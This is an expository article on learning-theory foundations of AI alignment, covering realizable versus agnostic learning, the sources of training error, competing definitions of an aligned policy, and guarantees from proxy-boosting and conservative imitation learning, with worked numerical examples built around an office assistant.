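# Learning aligned policies when the hypothesis class may contain none

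## Policy classes and the two settings of learning theory

To train a machine learning system, developers choose a set of candidate rules, such as every possible setting of a neural network's parameters, and run a procedure that searches the set for a rule that does well on the available data. AI alignment is the problem of making such a system behave as the people responsible for it intend. Many proofs that a training method yields a well-behaved system assume that the set contains a well-behaved rule. In learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much data a learner needs for a given guarantee, this assumption is called realizability. When it fails, the training method can work as designed and still return a rule that behaves badly, because the set contains no well-behaved rule.

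Learning theorists have studied learning with and without the assumption for decades, mostly on problems far simpler than the conduct of an AI system. On those problems, one can calculate how much less data a learner needs with the assumption than without it.

### Policies, losses and samples

A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to its next action or output, possibly at random. For example, an assistant might receive requests for work on a company's computers and have to carry out or decline each one. It observes the estimated cost of the work, the number of files the work would change, and whether the change is reversible. Suppose the developers allow only policies that carry out a request if its cost is below one limit and its file count is below another, and decline it otherwise. Each limit can take 1,000 values, so there are a million such policies. Together they form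 the policy class, written Π and called the hypothesis class in learning theory.

A loss scores a single decision, here as 0 if the decision matches what the company would have wanted and 1 if it does not. Requests, each with its right decision, come from a probability distribution D that nobody at the company knows. The expected loss L(π) of a policy π is the probability that π decides wrongly on a request from D. The developers cannot compute it, but they have a sample S of m past requests with their right decisions, each drawn independently from D. From this sample they can compute the empirical loss L_S(π), the share of requests that π decides wrongly. Empirical risk minimization is the training rule that returns a policy with the lowest empirical loss in the class.

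The company must also decide how much error it will tolerate. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) combine a loss, a distribution and an acceptable-loss threshold τ into what they call a proxy, or more plainly a requirement. The assistant's policy π is aligned if it meets the company's requirement, that is, if L(π) ≤ τ.

The developers could not avoid all trouble by searching every conceivable rule instead of a million, because of a classical result called the no-free-lunch theorem. For any learning algorithm, and any sample size smaller than half the number of possible situations, there is a distribution on which some rule makes no errors, yet the algorithm has a probability of at least 1/7 of returning a rule that errs at least 1/8 of the time. A sample carries no information about the right decision in situations it leaves out unless something connects them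 to the situations it covers. Choosing a class provides that connection by assuming, before the data arrive, that a certain kind of rule will work.

### The realizable setting

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a standard for learning under which such a bet can succeed, which theorists call probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. It has two tolerances: the accuracy ε is the largest acceptable expected loss of the result, and δ is the largest acceptable probability that the procedure fails because the sample was unrepresentative.

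In the realizable setting, the class contains a policy π* with L(π*) = 0. A class is PAC learnable in this setting if some algorithm, given a large enough sample, returns a policy with expected loss at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same algorithm must work for every ε and δ and every distribution for which such a π* exists, and the required sample size may depend only on ε and δ.

For a finite class the required size follows in a few lines. Since π* makes no errors, its empirical loss is zero, and so empirical risk minimization also returns a policy with zero empirical loss. It can therefore go wrong in only one way: a policy whose expected loss exceeds ε gets through the whole sample without a mistake. Such a policy decides a single random request correctly with probability at most 1 − ε, and all m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There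 are at most |Π| bad policies, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |Π| e^(−εm). Setting this to δ or less gives

m ≥ ln(|Π| / δ) / ε.

With a million policies, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is ln(100,000,000) / 0.01, or about 1,842. So fewer than two thousand past requests are enough for the company to pick, with 99% confidence, a policy that errs on at most 1% of requests. The sample can be this small because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies.

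### The agnostic setting

The argument leans on π* at the first step. Without a perfect policy the winner on the sample may have made mistakes too, and a mistake no longer disqualifies anyone. The agnostic setting drops the assumption and changes the promise to match. The learner must return a policy π̂ with

L(π̂) ≤ min L(π) + ε,

where the minimum runs over all π in Π. That minimum is the best-in-class loss. The right decision may now also vary between requests that look identical to the assistant.

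The usual proof for a finite class goes through uniform convergence, which means that the sample is large enough for the empirical loss of every policy in the class to lie close to its expected loss at the same time. For one fixed policy, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the two differ by more than t by 2e^(−2mt²). Summing over the class multiplies this by |Π|. Take t = ε/2 and require the total to be at most δ:

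m ≥ 2 ln(2|Π| / δ) / ε².

If every policy's empirical loss is within ε/2 of its expected loss, then the policy with the lowest empirical loss has an expected loss at most ε above that of the best policy in the class. Its expected loss is at most ε/2 above its empirical loss, which is no higher than the best policy's empirical loss. The best policy's empirical loss is in turn at most ε/2 above its own expected loss.

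For the same million policies and the same tolerances, the bound is about 382,000 requests, roughly two hundred times as many. Both figures are sufficient but not necessary. However, for binary decisions, matching worst-case lower bounds show that the change from 1/ε to 1/ε² is not an artefact of the proof. Intuitively, one error is enough to eliminate a policy when a perfect one exists, but distinguishing a policy that errs 5% of the time from one that errs 6% of the time requires comparing their observed error rates, which converge slowly to their true values.

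Similar results hold for infinite classes, with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of the richness of the class, replacing the logarithm of its size. These formulas are not very informative for large neural networks. A network with a billion 64-bit parameters belongs to a class of at most 2 to the power of 64 billion members, and even the realizable bound then requires about 4.4 trillion examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that the available complexity measures often give bounds too loose to explain how well modern networks generalize. The numbers for the assistant are useful for what they show about the assumption, not as forecasts for a language model.

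The agnostic setting requires more data, but its weaker guarantee is the greater drawback. In the realizable setting, 1,842 requests are enough for an error rate of at most 1%. In the agnostic setting, 382,000 requests are enough only for an error rate at most one percentage point above the best-in-class loss, however large that loss is.

### Three sources of loss

Suppose that the company wants every irreversible change declined, and that 4% of requests are cheap, touch few files and are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a contract. The policy with the best pair of limits carries these out, because rules of that form ignore reversibility. Suppose also that any rule based on the three observations gets another 1% of requests wrong, because requests that look identical sometimes call for different decisions. The ideal rule then has a loss of 1%, and the best policy in the class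 has a loss of 5%.

Let empirical risk minimization on the company's sample pick a slightly wrong pair of limits with an expected loss of 5.6%. And let the actual training procedure, which does not try all million pairs, stop early at a pair with 6.5%. The loss of the trained policy in excess of the ideal then splits into three parts:

- approximation error, the excess of the best policy in the class over the ideal rule: 5% − 1% = 4 points
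- estimation error, the excess of the empirical minimizer over the best policy in the class: 5.6% − 5% = 0.6 points
- optimization error, the excess of the policy that training returned over the empirical minimizer: 6.5% − 5.6% = 0.9 points

More data reduces only the estimation error. With a hundred times the sample, about 38 million requests, the agnostic bound guarantees that this error is at most 0.1 points, but the loss of the empirical minimizer still cannot fall below 5%. More computation or a better search method can reduce the optimization error, which exists because the reachable policies, those the training procedure can find with its data and compute, may be only part of the class. The optimization error can be negative when an unfinished search stops at a policy that does better on new requests than on the sample. None of these changes reduces the four points of approximation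 error.

A different class would lower the best-in-class loss. If the developers allow one pair of limits for reversible changes and another for irreversible ones, the class grows from a million policies to a million million, including one that declines every irreversible change. The best-in-class loss falls to 1%, while the sample size the agnostic bound requires rises only from about 382,000 to about 659,000. The improvement justifies the extra data here, but only because someone knew that the old policies ignored reversibility. Developers without that knowledge can only enlarge the class in every direction at once, which raises the estimation error, and in the limit the no-free-lunch theorem applies.

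### Why the two settings are equivalent, and what that leaves open

For binary decisions, the same classes are learnable in the realizable and agnostic settings, which is surprising because the agnostic setting seems to demand much more. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, and later several other groups, proved this indirectly by showing that each kind of learnability is equivalent to uniform convergence. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2024) gives a direct proof by converting any learner for the realizable setting into an agnostic one.

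Their construction first collects two sets of requests, one without the right decisions and one with them. For every pattern of decisions that some policy in Π would produce on the first set, it runs the realizable learner on that set as if the pattern were correct, and each run yields one candidate policy. It then tests all the candidates on the second set and keeps the one with the fewest errors.

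The second step works because the best policy in the class would produce one of the patterns. The pretence is harmless on that pattern because a policy in the class fits it perfectly. The realizable guarantee therefore applies, and the learner returns a candidate that disagrees with the best policy on at most a share ε/2 of requests, so its expected loss is at most ε/2 above the best-in-class loss. Choosing among finitely many candidates on a large enough second set adds at most another ε/2. For the assistant, the first set needs about 3,800 requests and the list of candidates has at most a million entries. For richer classes the list can grow exponentially with the size of the first set, and Hopkins and colleagues do not claim that the method is practical to run.

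The direct argument also works for some classes where uniform convergence, which the older argument needs, fails. Hopkins and colleagues give an example from Benedek and Itai, a class of rules that answer yes or no about points spread evenly between 0 and 1. One rule always answers yes, and every other rule answers yes on some finite set of points and no elsewhere. A single example is enough to learn this class. If the answer is yes, the learner returns the rule that always says yes. Otherwise it returns the rule that always says no, which is wrong only on a set of probability zero. Uniform convergence fails because, for any sample of points with the answer yes, some rule says yes on exactly those points, so it fits the sample perfectly but is wrong almost everywhere else. The equivalence between the two settings can still break when the set of possible outputs is infinite. A class can then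 encode the identity of each policy in the fine digits of its outputs, so that one noiseless example is enough to identify the policy, but the slightest noise makes the code unreadable.

None of this lowers the best-in-class loss. The equivalence concerns whether a learner can get close to the best policy in Π, and a class can be trivially learnable in both settings even if every policy in it is bad. For example, if a class's only policy carries out every request, a learner needs no data to find the best policy in it. If the company wants 30% of requests declined, that policy has a loss of 30%, even though the estimation and optimization errors are both zero. In the proof by Hopkins and colleagues, the best-in-class loss remains unchanged on the right-hand side of the guarantee throughout.

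The assistant's decision on one request also does not affect which request comes next. When decisions form a sequence, the agnostic guarantee takes much more data to achieve, and the blog post *An Incomplete Theory for RL* notes that for many policy classes the amount can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

### The question in these terms

For AI systems, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take the class to be a family of neural networks, or of policies that agents built on such networks carry out. They point out that even without estimation or optimization error, the member with the lowest expected loss may fail an important requirement if the loss hardly penalizes the failure or the distribution gives too little weight to the situations where it matters. That member may also fail because the class is inadequate. Even if the loss and the distribution capture the company's intention perfectly,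 every policy in Π may fall short of it.

Suppose the company sets its threshold at τ = 2%. The class then contains an aligned policy if and only if the best-in-class loss is at most 2%. With a single pair of limits, that loss is 5%, so an agnostic learner can satisfy its guarantee and still return a policy that fails the requirement. With two pairs, it is 1%, so a learner that comes within one percentage point of the best policy meets the requirement. An agnostic guarantee becomes an absolute one when combined with a bound on the best-in-class loss, but it does not provide that bound. Even if the class contains an aligned policy, whether training finds one also depends on the estimation and optimization errors.

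The company also does not see the three errors separately. When it measures an error rate of 6.5% on fresh requests, it knows that its current policy fails, but it cannot tell from one policy's error rate whether another pair of limits in the class would pass.

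## What it means for a class to contain an aligned policy

A limit on expected loss is one of several possible standards for counting a policy as aligned. Each standard defines a set of acceptable policies, and the class Π contains an aligned policy if at least one of its members is in that set. People who use different standards can therefore disagree about whether Π contains an aligned policy, even if they agree on how every policy in Π behaves.

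### Five standards

The company with the office assistant uses L(π) ≤ τ. With τ = 2%, it would accept an assistant that deletes the only copy of a contract on up to 2% of requests and makes no other errors.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, judge a policy by its effect on a whole society, for example through the tax rates it sets. Person i has a utility u_i(s) in each state s of the society, and a welfare function combines the utilities into one number, such as their average or the utility of the worst-off person. W^π(s) is the expected sum of welfare over all future steps if policy π acts from state s onwards, where each step counts γ times as much as the one before, for some γ below 1. A policy is aligned, within tolerances ε and δ, if for any state s the inequality

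W^π(s) ≥ max W^π′(s) − ε

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The maximum runs over all policies π′, not only those in Π.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a computable policy of this kind exists if a sufficiently accurate model of society's response to each action is available. For every state and action, their condition limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the model's forecast and the truth. If γ = 0.9 and utilities span a range of 1, total welfare spans a range of 10. With ε set to 5% of that range, the divergence must stay below about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so every forecast probability must be within 0.00013 of the true one. Because this condition is so hard to satisfy, they also define a weaker standard, under which a safe policy takes only actions after which the best policy could still achieve an expected welfare of at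 least ω. This floor is absolute, whereas some policy always comes within ε of the best, however low the best policy's welfare is.

The welfare standard also depends on how different people's utilities compare. Doubling the numbers that represent one person's utilities may change which policy has the highest average, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, instead use methods from voting theory, which work from people's rankings.

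Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua spread the intention over many requirements and draw them from a distribution T. A policy is aligned if it fails few of them:

P[L_r(π) > τ_r] ≤ η,

where r is a requirement drawn from T, L_r is the expected loss under r, and τ_r is its threshold. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua minimize the probability on the left, and the tolerance η turns their objective into a standard. A policy gains nothing by doing better than a threshold demands, so it cannot make up for failing one requirement by excelling at another. An average over all the losses would allow that.

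The company could also name a trusted demonstrator π_E, a person or system whose decisions it accepts, and ask the policy to match it:

E[TV(π(·|x), π_E(·|x))] ≤ ε.

The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions in situation x. Nobody has to define a good decision under this standard, but matching the demonstrator includes matching their faults. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that many human drivers roll slowly through stop signs where the law requires a full stop. An average over ordinary driving also gives rare hazards almost no weight. A car that would hit an obstacle half the time can therefore match human drivers better than a safer car that is slightly worse at predicting where they drive on a wide road.

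The strictest standard allows no violation on any input:

π(x) ∈ F(x) for every x,

where F(x) is the set of acceptable outputs for x. If the policy acts at random, this must hold with probability 1. The distribution of inputs plays no role.

### One class under different standards

With a single pair of limits, the assistant's class contains no policy that meets the 2% threshold. If the company's standard were instead that the assistant must never carry out an irreversible change, the same class would contain an aligned policy, because the assistant declines every request when both limits are at their lowest value. With two pairs of limits, the class contains a policy that meets the 2% threshold but none that decides every request correctly.

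Whether a class contains an aligned policy can depend on the definition of "aligned", even for the set of all computable language models, which is larger than any class developers could search. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that for some assignment of acceptable answers, every model in this set gives an unacceptable answer on infinitely many inputs. To build such an assignment, list all the models and reserve infinitely many inputs for each. On the inputs reserved for a model, every answer is acceptable except the one that model would give. The set then contains no policy without violations, but for every τ above zero it contains one with an expected loss of at most τ. This is because, for any distribution of inputs, some finite list of inputs has a total probability of at least 1 − τ, and a program can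 look up an acceptable answer for each input on the list.

Suzuki and colleagues also prove that training can make the probability of error as small as desired, given enough good data and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs are. They conclude that the impossibility result cannot explain the errors of real systems. This seems right for a fixed distribution of inputs. Their proof is less reassuring when someone is searching for inputs on which the model fails, because failures may then be common even if they are rare in ordinary use.

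The strict standard can also rule out a class because its models give every string a positive probability. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that many language models do this and so must produce falsehoods with positive probability. A class of such models contains no policy that is certain never to err, but it may contain one that errs once in a billion outputs.

### The policy that refuses everything

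Let the harm loss be the share of requests that the assistant carries out against the company's wishes. A policy that declines every request has a harm loss of zero, so it meets every harm threshold. If the standard consists only of such thresholds and Π includes this policy, the class contains an aligned policy, but the company still does not know whether it can have a useful assistant. Similarly, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a language model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. A program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else also makes no errors.

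The assumption becomes informative when the company also requires the assistant to be useful. Suppose the company wants 70% of requests carried out, and the assistant may decline at most 10% of these and have a harm loss of at most 1%. As before, 4% of all requests are cheap, touch few files and are irreversible. Suppose these irreversible requests are spread among the wanted ones so that any single pair of limits lets through the same share, f, of both groups. The harm loss is then at least 4f%. To keep it at 1%, f can be at most a quarter, so the assistant declines at least 75% of the wanted requests. The class therefore contains policies that meet either requirement but none that meets both.

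With a separate pair of limits for irreversible changes, the best policy errs on 1% of requests, so its harm loss is at most 1%. Even if all its errors were needless refusals, it would decline only 1.4% of the wanted requests. This class therefore contains a policy that meets both requirements.

Usefulness requirements must also make up a larger share of the distribution T than the tolerance η. If they make up 3% of T and η is 5%, a policy that refuses everything can still count as aligned. The welfare and demonstrator standards already account for usefulness. Under the welfare standard, refusing everything forgoes the benefits of carrying out requests, so it is near-optimal only if doing nothing is. Under the demonstrator standard, if the demonstrator carries out 70% of requests, a policy that refuses them all is at a distance of 0.7 from it.

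### Requirements that conflict

When a search finds no aligned policy, the remedy depends on how far one would have to widen the search to find one. The reachable policies are a subset of the hypothesis class Π, which is a subset of all rules that use the same input. A still larger set includes rules that use further facts about the situation. If even this set contains no aligned policy, the requirements conflict.

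Some conflicts are obvious. If a company tells its assistant to do whatever the director asks and never to make an irreversible change, no policy can obey both instructions when the director asks for one. Other conflicts take a proof to find. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied scores that estimate the probability that a person has some property, such as that a defendant will be arrested again. They considered three conditions for treating two groups fairly:

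- calibration within groups: of the people in either group who receive a score v, a share v have the property
- balance for the positive class: people who have the property receive the same average score in both groups
- balance for the negative class: people who lack the property receive the same average score in both groups

The two balance conditions generalize the demand for equal error rates, which was at issue in a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool for criminal justice in the United States. Critics found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk more often than white defendants. Its defenders answered that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

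To see the conflict, take two groups of 100 defendants, of whom 50 in the first and 20 in the second will be arrested again. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of people who will be arrested, so the totals are 50 and 20. Let y be the average score of those who will be arrested and x the average score of those who will not. By the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups, which gives two equations:

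50x + 50y = 50
80x + 20y = 20.

The first simplifies to x + y = 1 and the second to 4x + y = 1, so x = 0 and y = 1. Every defendant who will be arrested must therefore receive a score of 1, and every other defendant a score of 0. When the groups have different base rates (shares of people with the property), only a perfect predictor meets all three conditions. The argument applies to any method of scoring, so a larger class of scoring rules would not help.

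Requiring the conditions to hold only approximately helps little. Suppose the scores remain calibrated and people who will be arrested have an average score of 0.7 in both groups. People who will not be arrested then average 0.3 in the first group and 0.075 in the second. With these base rates, the ratio between these two averages stays at four however much prediction improves. To reduce the gap between them to 0.01, the average score for people who will be arrested must rise to about 0.987. Kleinberg and colleagues prove in general that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

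More information could therefore resolve this conflict in principle, unlike the one over the director's request. But nobody can expect to predict future arrests almost perfectly, so in practice someone has to drop a requirement or accept a much larger gap. For example, giving everyone in both groups a score of 0.35 satisfies both balance conditions, but the scores are then miscalibrated and don't distinguish between people.

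### Information missing from the input

Any rule based on the assistant's three observations gets at least 1% of requests wrong. This would happen if, say, 2% of requests were alike in cost, file count and reversibility, but the company wanted half of them declined because the files belonged to an ongoing lawsuit. Every rule that uses only these observations must treat the requests alike or choose at random, so it errs on half of them. In general, the lowest expected loss of any rule that observes x is

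E[min(p(x), 1 − p(x))],

where p(x) is the probability that the company wants a request that looks like x carried out.

If the company lowered its threshold from 2% to 0.5%, no class of rules on these observations would contain an aligned policy, however large the class or the sample. Adding a fourth observation, whether the files belong to a lawsuit, would make an aligned policy possible, but the class would have to grow to include rules that use it.

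### Behaviour the class cannot express

Sometimes the information is in the input but no policy in the class makes use of it. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which were the dominant kind of language model in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from the two words before it. Their example asks a model to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The right completions are "her mind" and "his mind". But in both cases a trigram model sees only the words "out of", so it gives "her mind" the same probability q in both. If the prompts are equally common and these are the only two completions, the error rate is

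½(1 − q) + ½q = ½.

No choice of q, and so no amount of training data, changes this.

Kalai and colleagues derive the same figure from the best-in-class loss of a simpler task, judging whether a completion is valid for a prompt. A language model can do this by accepting completions whose probability is above some cutoff. Let opt(G) be the lowest error rate of any judge that one can build this way from the model family. When each prompt has exactly one right answer among at least C choices, every model in the family has a generation error of at least

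2(1 − 1/C) · opt(G).

A judge built from a trigram model gives "her mind" the same verdict after both prompts, so it is right once and wrong once, and the same is true for "his mind". So opt(G) = ½, and with C = 2 the bound is again ½. The bound does not apply if "I don't know" counts as a right answer, because a trigram model could output that after "out of" in both cases and never be wrong.

The remedy is a larger class, but some ways of enlarging it require far more data than others. To use the first word of the sentence, a model of this type would need a context of eight words instead of two. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible contexts rises from 10⁸ to 10³², and Kalai and colleagues note that the data such models need grows exponentially with context length. Neural networks can take the whole sentence as input without learning a separate prediction for every context.

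A class can also be too small because the situation includes other agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that the best strategy against a class of opponents may lie outside that class. For example, suppose a player has to match the side of a coin an opponent shows, and one opponent always shows heads while another always shows tails. The player can do well against both only by watching and adapting, which neither constant strategy does.

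### Policies that training does not reach

Even when Π contains an aligned policy, the reachable policies may not include one, because the data may not be enough to single it out. A large enough network could store every person's birthday, so some setting of its parameters answers every birthday question correctly. But if a birthday never appears in the training data, the data provide no basis for choosing that setting over one that gives a wrong date. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the rate of false answers that also covers rarely mentioned facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

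The training objective can also lead away from an aligned policy. The standard pretraining loss rewards calibration, meaning that the probabilities a model gives to texts match how often those texts occur. Kalai and colleagues show that when the data leave some facts undetermined, a model that never errs cannot be calibrated. Pretraining therefore tends not to return the model that says "I don't know" whenever it lacks the answer, even if the class contains that model. In other cases, finding the policy would take too much computation. A network with a cipher's secret key built in could decrypt every message, but a training procedure that found this network from the encrypted messages alone would have broken the cipher.

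In all these cases, more data, a different loss or a better search method may allow training to find the policy, while a larger class is the wrong remedy. For birthdays, developers could also let the model consult a register, which adds the missing fact to the input.

It can be hard to tell from a model's behavior whether its class lacks a policy or training failed to find it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one. The task is difficult partly because these models receive text in chunks such as "EEP" instead of single letters. V3's wrong answers alone do not show whether some other setting of its parameters would count correctly without intermediate steps.

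Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that a training method can satisfy a set of requirements under two separate assumptions. The first is that a single policy in the class meets almost every requirement with some margin. The second is that an oracle, a subroutine that stands in for training, finds a nearly best policy for any weighting of the training requirements. They stress that the second assumption does not follow from realizability.

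## Guarantees that assume an aligned policy is in the class

The sample-size argument for the realizable setting assumes that a perfect policy exists but never identifies it. Several recent guarantees for AI systems have the same structure. Each assumes that a suitable policy, model or reward is in a given class, and each proof has a step that holds only because of this assumption.

### Meeting many requirements at once

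Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count a policy as aligned if it fails few of the requirements drawn from a distribution T. To train such a policy, developers draw n requirements from T. For each requirement i, they know the loss and the threshold τ_i, and they can sample situations from that requirement's own distribution. L_i(π) is the expected loss of policy π under requirement i. All losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1.

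The existence assumption is called margin realizability. For some γ above zero, a single policy π* in Π satisfies

P[L_r(π*) ≤ τ_r − γ] = 1,

where r is a requirement drawn from T. So π* meets almost every requirement, and always with at least γ to spare. For the office assistant with two pairs of limits, the best policy has a loss of 1% and the threshold is 2%, so γ can be at most 0.01. The class with one pair has no such policy for any γ. Nor does any class if T gives weight to requirements that forbid every violation, because a loss cannot fall below a threshold of zero.

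The second assumption concerns training. An oracle receives weights q_1, …, q_n that add up to 1 and returns a policy π in Π with

Σ q_i L_i(π) ≤ min Σ q_i L_i(π′) + ξ,

where the minimum runs over all π′ in Π and the error ξ is smaller than γ. In practice the oracle would be an ordinary training run that picks requirement i with probability q_i, draws an example for it and adjusts the network to reduce the loss. The slack that remains after the oracle's error is ρ = γ − ξ.

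Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua build a training method on this oracle and call it proxy-boosting:

1. Give every requirement the weight 1/n.
2. Call the oracle with the current weights to obtain a policy π_s.
3. Draw one fresh example for each requirement, and subtract τ_i from the loss of π_s on the example. The result is the observed violation of requirement i.
4. Multiply the weight of requirement i by e^(λ × observed violation), where λ is a fixed step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
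5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for B rounds, then return a mixture that picks one of the B policies at random for each episode.

Requirements that the recent policies failed gain weight, so the next training run concentrates on them. The theorem states that with λ = ρ/2 and

B ≥ 32 ln((n + 1)/δ) / ρ²

rounds, the mixture meets every training requirement with at least ρ/4 to spare, with probability at least 1 − δ.

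For 100 requirements, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 3,200 × ln(10,100), or about 29,500 rounds. Each round uses 100 fresh examples, for a total of about 2.95 million. Collecting that many examples may be feasible, but the method also needs 29,500 training runs, each of which uses additional data not included in the theorem's count. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of requirements, but it grows with the inverse square of the slack. At ρ = 0.01, the largest slack possible for the two-pair assistant, the method needs about 2.95 million rounds.

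The guarantee applies to the mixture's average loss, not to each policy in it. Suppose one requirement has a threshold of 10%, and 1,475 of the 29,500 policies always violate it while the others never do. The mixture's loss is then 5%, well within the guarantee, but one in twenty episodes uses a policy that always violates the requirement.

### Where the margin enters the proof

The first step of the proof is bookkeeping. Let every weight start at 1 and leave out the rescaling. After B rounds, the weight of requirement i is e to the power of λ times the sum of its observed violations. This weight cannot exceed the total weight of all the requirements. The total starts at n, and in each round its logarithm grows by at most λ times the weighted average of the observed violations, plus λ²/2. Taking logarithms and dividing by λB shows that, for every requirement,

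average violation ≤ average weighted violation + ln(n)/(λB) + λ/2.

This inequality holds for any sequence of policies, however bad.

The second step replaces observed violations with expected ones. Each round uses fresh examples, so the differences between the two tend to cancel over the B rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the replacement adds at most 2√(ln((n + 1)/δ)/(2B)) to the right-hand side.

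The existence assumption enters in the third step, which bounds the weighted violation in every round:

Σ q_i (L_i(π_s) − τ_i) ≤ Σ q_i (L_i(π*) − τ_i) + ξ ≤ −γ + ξ = −ρ.

The first inequality applies the oracle's guarantee with π* as the comparison policy, which is allowed only because π* is in Π. The second inequality follows from margin realizability. In the example with 100 requirements, the three steps together bound every average violation by −0.1 + 0.003 + 0.025 + 0.025, or about −0.047. The theorem's ρ/4 is rounder and weaker.

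The assistant with a single pair of limits shows how the third step can fail. The company wanted a harm loss of at most 1% and at most 10% of the wanted requests declined, but every pair of limits let through the same share f of harmful and wanted requests. With a weight of 0.9 on the harm requirement and 0.1 on the other, the weighted violation is at least

0.9(0.04f − 0.01) + 0.1(0.9 − f) = 0.081 − 0.064f.

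Even at f = 1, this is 0.017, so a perfect oracle would still return a policy with a positive weighted violation. The proof then has no negative term to offset the others.

Even when both assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the n training requirements. Under margin realizability, π* meets almost everything in T, but the method returns a mixture of other policies, and the proof does not limit how many unseen requirements that mixture fails. If the 100 requirements all concern particular kinds of files, an assistant could satisfy every one of them and mishandle all other kinds.

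Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many training requirements would prevent this in general. For single policies from a finite class, the number follows from the counting argument used in the realizable setting, provided the developers can compute each expected loss exactly. With a million policies and 369 randomly drawn requirements, it is 99% certain that every policy that meets all the requirements fails at most 5% of T. But this argument covers only the members of Π, not mixtures of them. Developers can still test the finished mixture on fresh requirements, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove a guarantee for such tests that holds for any class.

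### Acting only as far as the models agree

Boosting needs people who can write down the requirements. Imitation instead takes as its standard the behaviour of a demonstrator they trust. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an imitator in a world that never restarts. Earlier theory let the learner practise over many separate episodes, each with a fresh start. Without restarts, one early mistake can change everything that follows, so the imitator has no separate training phase. It can hand any decision to the demonstrator, and the aim is to do so less and less often.

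Here the class Π is a finite or countable list of models of the demonstrator. Each model is a policy that assigns a probability to every action, based on the entire history. Each has a positive prior weight w(π), and the weights sum to 1. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to the chosen action, then rescales the weights so they again sum to 1.

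At every step, the imitator ranks the models by weight. It counts a model as plausible if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it queries the demonstrator.

For example, suppose one plausible model assigns probability 0.7 to the demonstrator carrying out a request and 0.3 to the demonstrator declining it, while another assigns 0.5 to each. The imitator carries out the request with probability 0.5, declines it with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. If the models agreed completely, it would never ask.

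Cohen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where the demonstrator recommended restaurants to three clients of a travel agency. Each recommendation consisted of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client, the demonstrator said yes to each feature with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That gives 3¹² (531,441) possible demonstrators, and the imitator had a model of each. A client quit once some other set of probabilities explained the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own. The simulation had 32,768 time steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the demonstrator an average of about 487 times over 20 runs, and no client quit.

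The theorem on queries bounds the sum, over all time, of the cubed query probability. In expectation the sum is at most

|A| α⁻³ (24/w(π_d) + 12),

where |A| is the number of actions and π_d is the demonstrator's true policy. Because the sum is finite, the query probability tends to zero, although the queries may never stop entirely. As a forecast the bound is useless here. If all the models in the simulation start with equal weight, it comes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, whereas the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768.

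Safety depends on the demonstrator's true policy remaining among the plausible models. Cohen and colleagues prove that it does so at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w(π_d), which is 99% if α is a hundredth of w(π_d). As long as it does, the imitator's probability of action a after history h satisfies

π_i(a|h) ≤ (1 + θ(h)) π_d(a|h),

where θ(h) is the query probability. The imitator takes a on its own with probability at most π_d(a|h), because the lowest probability in a set cannot exceed that of any member. Queries add θ(h) π_d(a|h), the probability that the imitator asks and the demonstrator then chooses a. So if the demonstrator would never take an action in some situation, the imitator won't either, and if the demonstrator would take it once in a million times, the imitator does so at most twice in a million.

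Over t steps these factors multiply, and in the worst case an event could become 2^t times as likely. Cohen and colleagues use the decline in queries to limit this growth over long runs, assuming that the environment and demonstrator react the same way regardless of who chose the earlier actions. They conclude that a bad event becomes arbitrarily unlikely under the imitator if it is unlikely enough under the demonstrator. The required probability is discouragingly low, however. With two actions, a prior weight of 1/2 on the true policy and α = 0.005, keeping the probability of a bad event within 1,000 steps below 1% under their bound requires the demonstrator's probability to be below roughly 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The crude factor of 2^1000 gives the same guarantee when the demonstrator's probability is below about 10⁻³⁰³.

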